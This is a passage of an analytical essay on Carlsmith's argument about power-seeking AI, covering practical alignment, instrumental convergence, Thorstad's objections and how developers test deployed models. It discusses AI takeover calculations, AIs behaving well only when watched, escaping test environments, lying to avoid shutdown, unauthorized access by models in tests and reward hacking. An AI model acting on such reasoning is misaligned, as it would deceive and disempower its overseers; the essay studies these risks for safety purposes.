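In a later online comment, Carlsmith acknowledged that his report should have been clearer about this gap. His general argument that planning leads to power-seeking goes from misaligned behavior on some inputs to power-seeking on some inputs. To draw conclusions about the inputs a system will actually receive, he wrote, we need a much more holistic assessment of how difficult it is to control the system's objectives, abilities and circumstances. He described his report's treatment of this question as more a catalog of challenges than a direct argument. This concession is significant because premise 3 is about practical PS-alignment.

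### How rare bad inputs would have to be

Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding it is to have no bad inputs at all. Suppose every input has the same small probability p of being bad, independently of the others. A single input is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and N inputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one bad input is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million and the system receives ten million inputs, the chance of at least one bad input is about 99.995%, so the system is almost certain to be practically PS-misaligned. The chance passes 50% after roughly 700,000 inputs. If p is one in a billion, the chance over ten million inputs is only about 1%, so the system will probably be practically PS-aligned.

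Training might have removed the tendency to seek power altogether, at least on the kinds of input the system will receive. In that case p is zero, and the number of inputs makes no difference. If we think this is as likely as not, and that otherwise p is one in a million, the chance of at least one bad input falls from near certainty to about 50%. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the system has the tendency at all. Citing the huge number of inputs as proof that something must go wrong assumes that p is above zero, which is a large part of what we wanted to find out.

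Carlsmith discusses a related possibility, which he credits to the researcher Josh Clymer. Developers might be able to test far fewer dangerous situations than an AI encounters in use, so failures too rare to show up in testing could appear later, even if the situations in testing and in use were of exactly the same kind. The number of tests also limits how low a value of p developers can establish.

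The formula does not hold when inputs are correlated, as real ones usually are. Suppose the ten million inputs come from 1,000 standard tasks, each repeated 10,000 times with trivial changes, and each task is either bad every time or harmless every time. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, the chance that the system meets any bad inputs is about 0.1%, rather than 99.995%. The average number of bad inputs is still ten, because in the rare case where a task is bad, the system seeks power 10,000 times. That could be much worse than ten isolated failures, although people might notice it sooner.

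The chance of at least one bad input is at most N times p, however the inputs are related. With p at one in a billion and ten million inputs, that is at most 1%, so the reassuring figure holds even if the inputs are correlated. The alarming figure, with p at one in a million, depends on how the inputs are related. The chance could be as low as one in a million, if all the inputs were good or bad together, or as high as 100%.

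The value of p is also hard to determine. Users don't choose prompts at random, and some look for ones that make a system misbehave. Under the 2021 definition these prompts are inputs like any other, though Carlsmith now prefers to treat the search for them as a kind of misuse. A system that plans strategically might also wait to seek power until doing so would work. It would then misbehave on the inputs that offered the best opportunities, and its good behavior on millions of ordinary inputs would be weak evidence of how it would behave on those.

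The acceptable chance that a system will seek power depends on how much harm would result. Carlsmith notes that we don't build bridges to withstand nuclear attack, but we should build a storage facility that way if it held a virus that could kill nearly everyone. If an AI system could do comparable harm, even a 1% chance that it would receive an input that makes it seek power during its lifetime would be alarming.

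### Is the definition too easily met?

One might object that almost anybody would seek power in some situation. Suppose a conscientious personal assistant learns that her employer is about to poison a city's water supply and can stop him only by locking him out of his own company. Most of us would want her to do it. If one such case is enough to make an agent misaligned, then nearly every decent person is misaligned, and it isn't alarming to learn that an AI is too.

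This objection works well against using full PS-alignment as a test of whether a system is dangerous. Carlsmith agrees that almost all humans will seek power in some circumstances, especially when it is easy to get. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. He calls it "a red flag" if a system would harm people or seize power over them in some physically possible situation, but he says practical alignment is what ultimately matters. The assistant will almost certainly never have an employer who plans a mass poisoning, so she can be practically PS-aligned even though she isn't fully PS-aligned.

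Carlsmith returns to the comparison in a later comment, where he distinguishes AIs that would kill their users as soon as they had a decent chance of success from AIs that mostly have good motives but would disempower their users in "distant cases with difficult trade-offs". He thinks many human assistants are like the latter. Both kinds might behave well in a given deployment, and could then count as practically PS-aligned. But he admits it seems odd to say we have solved the alignment problem if our AIs are effectively prisoners waiting for a chance to kill us. He wonders whether he should talk instead about solving the problem of existential risk from power-seeking AI, which is what he really cares about.

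One might add on Yudkowsky's behalf that the comparison with human assistants is too reassuring about distant cases, because scale makes them less remote.

If only one person in a million ever faces a certain situation, a model that does the work of ten million human assistants would face it about ten times on average. A very capable model will also have more ways than a human to gain power in each situation.

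So the appeal to practical alignment only partly answers the objection. Widely used AI systems may well meet cases that seem far-fetched for any one person, but their behavior in those cases could still be harmless or even admirable. In the poisoning case, it isn't clear that locking the employer out would reflect a problem with the assistant's objectives.

The definition may also be too broad in another way. In an exchange with a commenter, Carlsmith considered AIs that cooperate, obey the law and end up with most of the world's power, which they use for strange goals of their own. If the resulting future had very little value, he was inclined to call these AIs practically PS-misaligned. But he saw a case for reserving the term for AIs that seek power uncooperatively, for example through violence or lawbreaking. That would narrow the definition, and we could apply it without first deciding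 how good the future would be.

### Safe and dangerous inputs

In his 2025 essays, Carlsmith concentrates on situations in which power-seeking could succeed. He says in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. He defines dangerous inputs as situations in which an AI has a genuine option to do this successfully. On safe inputs it has no such option, so developers can observe its behavior without risking a catastrophe.

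An input can be dangerous without being bad, as when an AI could easily copy itself to an outside server but doesn't try. If the AI tries to escape from a sealed test environment and has no chance of succeeding, the input is bad but not dangerous. The systems to worry about are those that will receive inputs that are both bad and dangerous.

Developers can't simply test an AI on the most dangerous inputs, because a failure might be irreversible. They have to infer its behavior on those inputs from its behavior on safe ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had it. And an AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually encounter, not on every one imaginable. This applies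 the 2021 idea of practical PS-alignment to dangerous inputs.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith uses this point against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AIs trained with current methods will have alien drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks AIs with such drives could still be safe. An AI that classifies pictures of cats only has to get enough cases right, so it can disagree with humans about some pictures and fail on some images designed to fool it. He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, but was speaking only for himself.

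The analogy shows that strange behavior on some inputs needn't make a system useless or unsafe. It is a weaker guide to how reliable an AI must be, because a mislabeled cat does very little harm, while a successful takeover might be permanent. Carlsmith sets a stricter standard for dangerous inputs, requiring the AI's motives to produce safe behavior on any it encounters. He also says it seems extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than humans and have alien drives to reject opportunities for power.

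Counting only dangerous inputs also changes the calculation. If just 10,000 of a system's ten million inputs are dangerous, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to power-seeking, the chance that the system seeks power on at least one of them is about 1%. But the rate may be higher than on ordinary inputs, because power-seeking is more likely to succeed on dangerous ones, and a system that responds to incentives may be more inclined to try it there. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be about 63%.

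Both safe and dangerous inputs can occur before or after deployment. An AI may meet a dangerous input during training if its training environment gives it a way to escape. Carlsmith notes that inputs after deployment can all be safe if there is enough powerful oversight. Two inputs can even look identical to the AI and differ only in whether anyone could stop it.

People can avoid dangerous inputs almost entirely by confining an AI or giving it a very narrow job, but they then lose much of its usefulness, since the most valuable tasks tend to involve real influence over the world. Inputs that are safe for a less capable AI can also become dangerous as its abilities grow. Carlsmith suggests that even an extended conversation between a human and a sufficiently manipulative superintelligence might be too dangerous to use as a test.

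## The step from strategic planning to power-seeking

An AI system can pursue the wrong objectives without seeking power. Carlsmith connects the two with what he calls the instrumental convergence hypothesis. It concerns APS systems that aren't fully aligned and whose misaligned behavior includes some strategically aware planning toward problematic objectives. Carlsmith claims that such systems will usually, though not necessarily, fall short of full PS-alignment too.

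The hypothesis requires the system to seek power on only one physically possible input, so someone could accept it and still doubt that the system will seek power often, seek much power, or ever receive that input. The hypothesis also leaves out many systems, such as planners with acceptable objectives and systems whose only misaligned behavior is more like a reflex, as when a person pulls a hand away from a hot stove.

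Carlsmith stresses that this claim is empirical rather than conceptual. He can imagine an APS system that plans toward problematic objectives but doesn't seek power on any input. Whether the systems people build will be like that depends on how they build them.

Carlsmith's reason for the hypothesis is that power is, almost by definition, useful for achieving objectives. A system planning toward a problematic objective will usually have some incentive to gain power, and strategic awareness puts it in a position to notice that incentive. He repeats Nick Bostrom's list of things that would serve nearly any goal, which includes survival, unchanged goals, greater cognitive ability, better technology and resources. He also mentions a simple game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to seize blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding. He isn't sure how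 much planning this involved.

One can make the same argument by counting options. Suppose an agent can go through only one of two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second lets the agent choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally common among possible agents, three quarters of them will have their favorite outcome behind the second door. Alexander Turner and his colleagues have proved similar theorems showing that most goals, in a certain sense of "most", favor keeping options open.

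Developers don't pick an agent's goals at random, and real options are not equally easy to reach. In a 2024 essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith cites a comparison by Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect that a particular car won't run. We can predict what agents will do by counting goals if developers have very little control over which goals their systems end up with. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question how much control they have.

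### A prediction with three conditions

For a particular circumstance C, Carlsmith turns the hypothesis into a more definite prediction. We should expect a system to seek power in C, by default, if three conditions hold:

- (a) In C, the system would be planning toward a problematic objective.
- (b) Seeking power in C would serve that objective.
- (c) The models it plans with put it in a position to recognize this.

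Any of these conditions can fail. Carlsmith's definition of a planner doesn't require it to plan all the time, so a system might plan on one input and act out of habit on the next, in which case (a) fails. Condition (b) can fail if a task ends in ten seconds and the system cares about nothing later, because it may not have time to gain power and use it. AlphaGo doesn't meet (c), since its models cover only the Go board.

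Suppose the electrical grid controller, which supplies only town A during certain storms, is strategically aware and plans to produce this result. We should expect it to seek power during one of these storms if the calculations are too hard for its own computers and an unguarded data center is within its reach. It would be planning toward a problematic objective, the data center would help, and it would be in a position to know this. A real power company may never face this combination, but it is physically possible, which is all the hypothesis requires.

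The hypothesis is plausible because there are so many possible inputs that we can usually construct one on which a given objective makes power worth having. Its conclusion is weak for the same reason, because someone arguing about the inputs a system will in fact receive can't choose them in this way.

### A grid controller that ignores power

Carlsmith describes a possible exception using the grid controller. This version understands what it could do with more computers and plans strategically to send electricity only to town A, but it never considers a plan that involves seeking power. It would be misaligned, since town B still gets no electricity, but it could be fully PS-aligned.

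Training might produce such a system. Developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they observe, and perhaps any reasoning about it they detect. The system could then learn habits of thought that steer it away from plans to seek power, even if its other misaligned behavior survived. Carlsmith says it would be "great news" if this turned out to be easy.

Carlsmith suspects that planning without noticing the usefulness of power would be "a delicate dance". The controller has a broad and accurate model of the world, which it uses to find ways of supplying town A. It must overlook every case where power would help, although it knows everything it would need to notice them. Garfinkel offered humans as a counterexample, since most of us rarely consider murdering anybody, perhaps because our upbringing has reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith replies that murder would seldom serve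 our objectives anyway, partly because we care about not killing people and partly because of what would happen to us afterwards. So it makes sense for us not to waste time thinking about it. He expects people to consider murder much more often where it does serve their objectives, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless and violent place.

The 2024 essay distinguishes between failing to consider a plan you would reject and failing to consider one you would accept. If somebody asks you to fetch coffee, you probably don't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and you would reject the plan at once if you did. A sociopath who feels no guilt might likewise never think of robbing an elderly neighbor, but the robbery would have been a good plan by his own standards.

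A grid controller resembles the person fetching coffee if its objectives count heavily against gaining unauthorized power. Condition (b) then fails because seizing the data center would not serve its objectives as a whole. Carlsmith thinks making such a system is about as hard as giving a system good objectives in general. If the controller merely overlooks the data center, it resembles the sociopath. All three conditions then hold, but the prediction about the controller is wrong.

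We could tell the two controllers apart by pointing out the data center. The first would still leave it alone, but the second might act on the suggestion. A message describing the plan is a physically possible input, so a controller that is safe only because it has never considered the plan is not fully PS-aligned. To be an exception to the hypothesis, it would have to avoid seeking power even when an operator, an attacker or another AI system suggested it. Carlsmith admits that the line between overlooking a plan and disliking it is blurry, and either description might fit the same habit in a trained system.

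Training that selects against observed power-seeking has another limit. A system penalized for hacking might learn not to hack, or it might learn only not to hack where developers could see it, and both would earn the same score. Carlsmith therefore asks how far such selection can prevent power-seeking across all physically possible inputs, including those unlike anything in training, but he leaves the question open. The grid controller shows that the hypothesis could be false of a real system, but we would need evidence about training to know whether such systems will be common.

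### Billion-dollar companies and billion-dollar checks

One objection is that people also plan strategically, yet most don't seem especially hungry for power. Carlsmith agrees that planning alone doesn't produce power-seeking, which depends on how an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances fit together. Most of us live under laws, among people about as capable as we are, and we have little time and moral convictions that we care about for their own sake. Under those conditions, trying to become a billionaire is usually a poor use of a life, but walking across the street for a billion-dollar check would be worth the small effort.

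The example shows that condition (b) is ambiguous. Take someone who would love to have a billion dollars but doesn't want to spend twenty years building a company. The money would help her with nearly everything she wants, and she knows it. If that is enough to satisfy (b), she meets every condition for predicting that she will start a company, except that her objectives aren't problematic. Yet the prediction is wrong, and she isn't making a mistake, because she has weighed the money against the twenty years of work.

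We could read (b) more strictly, so that it holds only if seeking power would serve the agent's objectives better than anything else it could do, taking the downsides into account. The prediction then becomes hard to deny, because a good planner that can recognize its best option will normally take it. But (b) also becomes much harder to show, because the fact that power is useful for almost any goal establishes only the weaker reading.

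This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which requires power-seeking on only one input, and the check provides a case where gaining power requires giving up almost nothing. But the check doesn't show that people will seize power at one another's expense.

Nobody loses anything in Carlsmith's example, but if the check belonged to a neighbor, many people would return it. Misaligned power-seeking is unintended, so it is more like people taking what they know they shouldn't. Carlsmith adds that human power-seeking is dangerous enough even with ethics and law to restrain it, and many historical examples support this.

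Others object that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will not share this history. This partly misses Carlsmith's argument, which rests on the usefulness of power rather than on human ambition. A better version of the objection is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will try to produce systems that don't seek power, and they may find it fairly easy.

### How much the definitions assume

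Carlsmith says he tried to define agentic planning and strategic awareness so that something like the validity of the three-part prediction is built in. A system counts as a planner only if its behavior is close enough to planning for us to predict what it does by assuming that it plans. This is in some tension with his statement that the hypothesis is empirical.

Suppose a system appears to meet all three conditions, even on the strict reading of (b), but repeatedly doesn't seek power. We could call it a counterexample, or we could decide that its planning is too patchy for it to count as an APS system. If we always chose the second response, no evidence could count against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis would also apply to fewer systems. Premises 1 and 2, on feasibility and incentives, would then have to be about systems whose planning is robust enough to follow up an opportunity for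 power wherever one arises. Most customers won't ask for planning that robust. For example, a company that wants its deliveries scheduled has no use for a planner that would also notice how stealing a data center could help.

Carlsmith warns against this slippage between weaker and stronger concepts. A reader might count a coding assistant as an APS system under premise 1 because it can plan a week's work and answer questions about off-switches. Under premise 3, the same reader might expect it to pursue every advantage, as a chess program does. Each step could seem reasonable even if no single system fitted both descriptions. Readers can avoid this mistake by setting a standard for planning before judging premise 1 and keeping to it.

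Some of the hypothesis remains empirical whichever standard we choose. We still have to find out how often the three conditions occur together in systems people build, and whether a system that plans well in one situation also plans well in very different ones.

In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches an argument that doesn't rely on the ideas of planning or objectives. It starts with a system that has brought about a certain kind of outcome, X, in many complicated situations. If we have reason to think this behavior will carry over to a new situation, and if seeking power would promote X there, we should expect the system to seek power.

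This version avoids arguments about what the system is trying to do, but it depends almost entirely on whether the behavior will carry over to new situations. Suppose a grid controller has kept the lights on through heat waves, floods and equipment failures, using only the power company's computers. In a new kind of storm, it can keep them on only by taking over other computers. Its record fits both "it keeps the lights on" and "it keeps the lights on by permitted means" equally well, but only the first description leads us to expect power-seeking in the storm. Carlsmith concedes that the argument is weaker if developers have trained a system to produce X without any power-seeking they could observe, which is how most developers would want to train it.

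### Two wordings of premises 3 and 4

Carlsmith's report contains a short version of the six-premise argument in its abstract and a fuller one in its introduction. The hypothesis enters the argument at a different point in each version.

| | Full wording | Short wording |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | Systems that never seek power in misaligned ways, on any input they would meet if deployed, will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy. | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. |
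| Premise 4 | Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways, with high impact. | Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, with high impact. |

The full wording of premise 3 is about power-seeking, so anyone defending it has to argue that problematic objectives lead to power-seeking before reaching premise 4. The short wording mentions only misalignment, so it is easier to accept: a system could satisfy it by failing town B in a storm. Anyone using the short wording then has to defend the step to power-seeking under premise 4, along with the claim of great damage.

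Either wording can express a sound argument, but mixing them leaves a gap. Suppose a reader gives the short premise 3 a probability of 80% and thinks there is a 50% chance that the difficulty extends to power-seeking if the premise is true. The full premise 3 should then get about 40%. If the reader instead combines the 80% with a probability for the full premise 4, which assumes misaligned power-seeking, the final estimate will be twice as high as it should be because it leaves out the doubt about power-seeking.

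Carlsmith's published version uses the short wording. It appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Thorstad reproduces the six premises in his 2026 paper and says he took them directly from the chapter, except that he added labels and removed the conditions that tie each premise to the ones before it. In an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he had attributed the same wording to the chapter, which was then forthcoming.

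The short wording of premise 3 is probably a compression of the full premise, not a change to Carlsmith's argument. When he announced the shorter version in 2023, he quoted from its conclusion, which describes the difficulty as ensuring that AI systems don't seek power over humans in unintended ways. This is much closer to the full premise than to the short wording. But readers who know only the six short sentences could easily take premise 3 to be a claim about misalignment of any kind. The full wording is better for judging the argument under the definition of practical PS-misalignment, since it mentions the inputs.

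### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's complaint is that people use the phrase "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength. He distinguishes three:

- **Goal realization:** Some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for many different goals and in many situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** Many different intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
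- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** Many different intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with existentially catastrophic results.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument often establish goal realization and then assume goal pursuit without arguing for it. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. This is the same ambiguity as in condition (b), since the money would serve some of his objectives but robbing a bank would not serve his objectives as a whole.

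The step to catastrophic goal pursuit is even larger. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. But few people would rob a bank for money, and hardly anybody tries to gain total and permanent control over humanity. Most people wouldn't want such control even if they could have it.

Defenders often appeal to misalignment to explain why strategic planning would lead to power-seeking. They argue that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, and that misaligned agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that the first claim is plausible only for mild misalignment, while the second requires severe misalignment. He says a severely misaligned agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or might value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh that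 harm.

Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. When researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few unwatered tomato plants, it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys for their own sake and neglected the chests. But these systems were simple, and Thorstad sees no example nearly as severe as the argument requires. He expects more capable systems, with experience of a much wider range of situations, to make fewer such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone on Earth with tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

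That last piece of evidence is weak, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question is better evidence of understanding than of motivation. Carlsmith had already argued in 2021 that advanced systems would probably understand what we want them to do, and that the difficulty would be getting them to pursue it for its own sake. The Claude models that gained unauthorized access to computer systems in Anthropic's tests could presumably have explained why this was wrong. But nothing they did resembled an attempt to disempower humanity, so those cases don't refute Thorstad. His central point, that a mildly bad objective is not evidence of a catastrophic one, doesn't depend on GPT-4o's answer.

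If Carlsmith claims only that power-seeking happens on some inputs, the objection does little to weaken the instrumental convergence hypothesis. Thorstad says he would bend his scruples from time to time, and an agent that bends them to gain power on just one possible input already meets the hypothesis's standard, whether or not anything catastrophic follows.

The full premise 3 is easier to challenge because it concerns inputs that systems would actually encounter if deployed. A defender has to show that the systems would seek power on some of those inputs, and the usefulness of power isn't enough to show this. But the premise doesn't require them to seek much power. A system that lies once to avoid a shutdown would qualify, so the defender needs to show something like goal pursuit, but not goal pursuit that leads to catastrophe.

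The amount of power begins to matter at premise 4. A trillion dollars of damage is far more than a bank robbery would cause, though far less than world domination would, and many smaller acts by many systems could add up to it. The objection is strongest against premise 5, on the disempowerment of humanity, but even there Thorstad may ask for slightly too much. The argument doesn't need many kinds of agent to seek catastrophic power if one dangerous model runs in many copies. Nor does each system have to seek total control from the start. Carlsmith notes in the 2024 essay that AIs might at first seek only somewhat more freedom or resources, although he expects that any takeover would at some point involve AIs aiming at it directly.

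So the phrase "some inputs" protects the early part of the argument from Thorstad's objection largely by moving the objection to a later part. A defender who uses the phrase to make premise 3 easier to accept can't use the same evidence to show that the power-seeking will be severe.

### Power-seeking as one option among several

By 2024 Carlsmith had come to think that arguments about AI risk, including his own, moved too quickly from the usefulness of power to the conclusion that an AI would seek it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* frames the question as whether an AI would prefer its best plan for taking over the world or its best alternative that doesn't involve a takeover. The same comparison works for smaller kinds of power-seeking, such as resisting a shutdown.

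The AI faces this choice only if it makes plans, carries them out and cares about outcomes far enough in the future. It also has to consider seeking power, and the grid controller that ignores power doesn't do this.

After that, the choice depends on how good the best alternative is, how much the AI wants what a successful takeover would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith calls the second of these ambition and the third inhibition. Suppose we could put them all on one scale. If the alternative is worth S, success is worth A, the inhibitions subtract I, failure is worth F and the chance of success is p, then seeking power is the better option when

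p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S.

This is a simplification, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI's attitudes combine this neatly. But it helps with an example from his 2025 essay, in which an employee could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Say that her present life is worth 100 to her, getting caught is worth −50, and the money and life on the run are worth 160, minus 20 because she dislikes lying and stealing. The theft is then worth 45, much less than 100, so she doesn't attempt it. She would need about a 79% chance of success before stealing became the better option. If her dislike of lying and stealing subtracted 70 instead, even certain success would be worth only 90, so becoming a better hacker wouldn't change her decision.

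The older arguments for AI risk mostly avoid this calculation by assuming that the AI is overwhelmingly powerful. If it is almost sure to succeed, p is close to 1 and failure hardly matters. If it can also choose among many routes to a takeover, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out, for instance by deceiving people in a way that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. This brings I close to zero, and the inequality becomes A > S, so even a slight preference for A over S is enough.

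A small drop in an AI's power can make a takeover no longer worth attempting. Bostrom imagined an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists. If a takeover attempt carried even a 1% risk that someone would destroy the paperclip, the attempt would leave the AI with at most a 99% chance of having one, so it would do better not to try.

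An agent's other motives can also affect whether it seeks power. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip but also wants to spend the coming week with his family, and conquering the world would take him away from them for a month. The kind of takeover available matters just as much. A person might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want one he could gain only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

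Readers of the 2024 essay disagreed about how attractive the peaceful alternatives would be. One commenter argued that an AI with strange goals could sell its labor and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips, without the losses and risks of a war. Another expected AIs to see almost no value in what humans could offer them, and thought that an AI forced to behave well would choose plans that looked harmless but gradually improved its position. They disagreed, in effect, about the size of S, which developers might be able to influence.

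A critic also complained that the 2021 report ignored an AI's costs and benefits, and said that Thorstad and others had been pointing this out for some time. Carlsmith replied that the report addressed this in section 4.3.3, on controlling a system's circumstances, which contains the comparison with Bob the contractor. He also pointed to the billion-dollar company and to his discussion of short-term objectives. The critic withdrew the complaint and apologized.

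Carlsmith was right that his report included the trade-off, but the hypothesis, which concerns a system's incentives with other things equal, did not. Section 4.3.3 covers cases where other things are not equal. In the 2024 essay, he calls the report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the details of an AI's motives and choices. In his reply to the critic, he described the report's treatment of instrumental convergence as one of its weakest parts.

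Carlsmith still finds the hypothesis reasonable as a claim about some inputs. For the inputs that systems will actually receive, he said he knew of no very clean argument for expecting harmful power-seeking, except in AIs that could take over easily and in many ways. In his 2025 essay, he expects AI agents to meet the conditions on planning and motivation by default, but finds it much less clear that seeking power will be their best option, even if they are superintelligent.

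## Testing whether a real system would seek power on some deployment input

Carlsmith knows of no clean argument that leads from the usefulness of power to what a deployed system will do, so anyone who wants to know about a particular system has to test it. One confirmed case of misaligned power-seeking on a real deployment input shows that the system is practically PS-misaligned. Passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it is practically PS-aligned, because an untested input could still trigger such behavior, but it can put a probable upper limit on how common those inputs are.

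If a system seeks power in a laboratory test, the input was physically possible, so one such case is enough to show that the system isn't fully PS-aligned. But Carlsmith's premise 3 is about the inputs that systems would encounter if deployed. An experimenter who sees power-seeking in an invented situation must therefore also argue that users will put the system in a similar one.

### How much clean tests can show

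Suppose a developer runs n independent tests on inputs chosen at random from those the system will receive, and the system never seeks power. If it seeks power on a fraction p of such inputs, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, we can set this probability to 5% and solve for p. Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

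p ≈ 3/n.

If a system shows no power-seeking in n tests, the statistical rule of three lets us be 95% confident that its rate of power-seeking is no higher than about 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would produce n clean tests less than 5% of the time. A developer needs about three thousand clean tests to put the limit at one in a thousand, and about thirty million to put it at one in ten million.

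Even thirty million tests may be too few. To keep the chance of any power-seeking over ten million inputs to 1%, the developer would have to show that the rate is below one in a billion, which takes about three billion tests. That is 300 times the number of inputs the system will receive in use, and the ratio is the same whatever the size of the deployment.

How much a clean result should reassure us also depends on what we believed before the tests. Suppose we thought there was a 50% chance that training had removed the tendency to seek power entirely, and a 50% chance that the system still sought power on one input in a million. Three million clean tests should then raise our confidence that the tendency is gone to about 95%. If the alternative were one input in a billion, the same tests would leave our confidence at about 50%.

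The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in deployment, and that the developer notices every failure. Thirty million variations on a thousand tasks are not independent tests. If a system behaves well whenever it suspects that somebody is checking, the formula doesn't apply. If graders miss half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many tests.

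Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can respond to the same input in different ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74%. The requests were for help with misuse and did not involve power-seeking, but a test for power-seeking would have the same problem, because a model that behaves well on a prompt a hundred times may still seek power on it another time.

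### Getting realistic inputs

Nobody can write thirty million careful tests by hand. A developer can still learn a good deal by working through these steps:

1. Describe the inputs the system will receive, including who will use it, for what tasks, and with which tools and permissions.
2. Sample such inputs from real use, or simulate them.
3. Search for rare failures with methods that find them faster than random sampling does.
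4. Extrapolate from the worst cases to the number of inputs expected after release.
5. Monitor the system after release and compare its behavior with the forecast.

For a chatbot, the obvious source of realistic inputs is what people have already typed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses these inputs. The company takes users' conversations with an existing model, removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count the misbehavior in these replies, and OpenAI uses the resulting rate to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same graders on its real conversations.

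The team tested this on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, correctly predicted 7. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

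The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Changes in user requests contributed much less, and without the software differences the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

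These figures are unusual because they are evidence about ordinary deployment inputs. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking, in which the model does what training rewarded instead of what its designers wanted. That comes close to Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behavior, and it happened with real users. But none of the 20 categories OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.4 concerns attempts to gain or keep power, so the figures leave the question of practical PS-alignment open.

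OpenAI also searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed in advance, and found none. By the rule of three, any new kind would occur in at most about one in 233,000 replies. Williams and colleagues claim only to have ruled out new kinds as common as one in 35,000, because they assumed their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%.

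The ChatGPT conversations also exclude most of the situations in which a model could do much with power. OpenAI left out business customers, outside developers' applications, conversations with file attachments, and Codex, its coding agent. Agents are harder to simulate because their inputs include whatever their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

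OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, giving the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When a GPT-5.4-based judge was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

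Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. OpenAI points out that people who volunteered their conversations may have left out sensitive ones, and that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may not trigger the failures that occur in current use.

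### Finding rare failures and extrapolating from them

When failures are rare, nearly all random samples are harmless. Angell and colleagues therefore alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer. Each time it gives that answer, the tester counts one thousandth of a failure. The average over many samples estimates how often the original model fails. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples.

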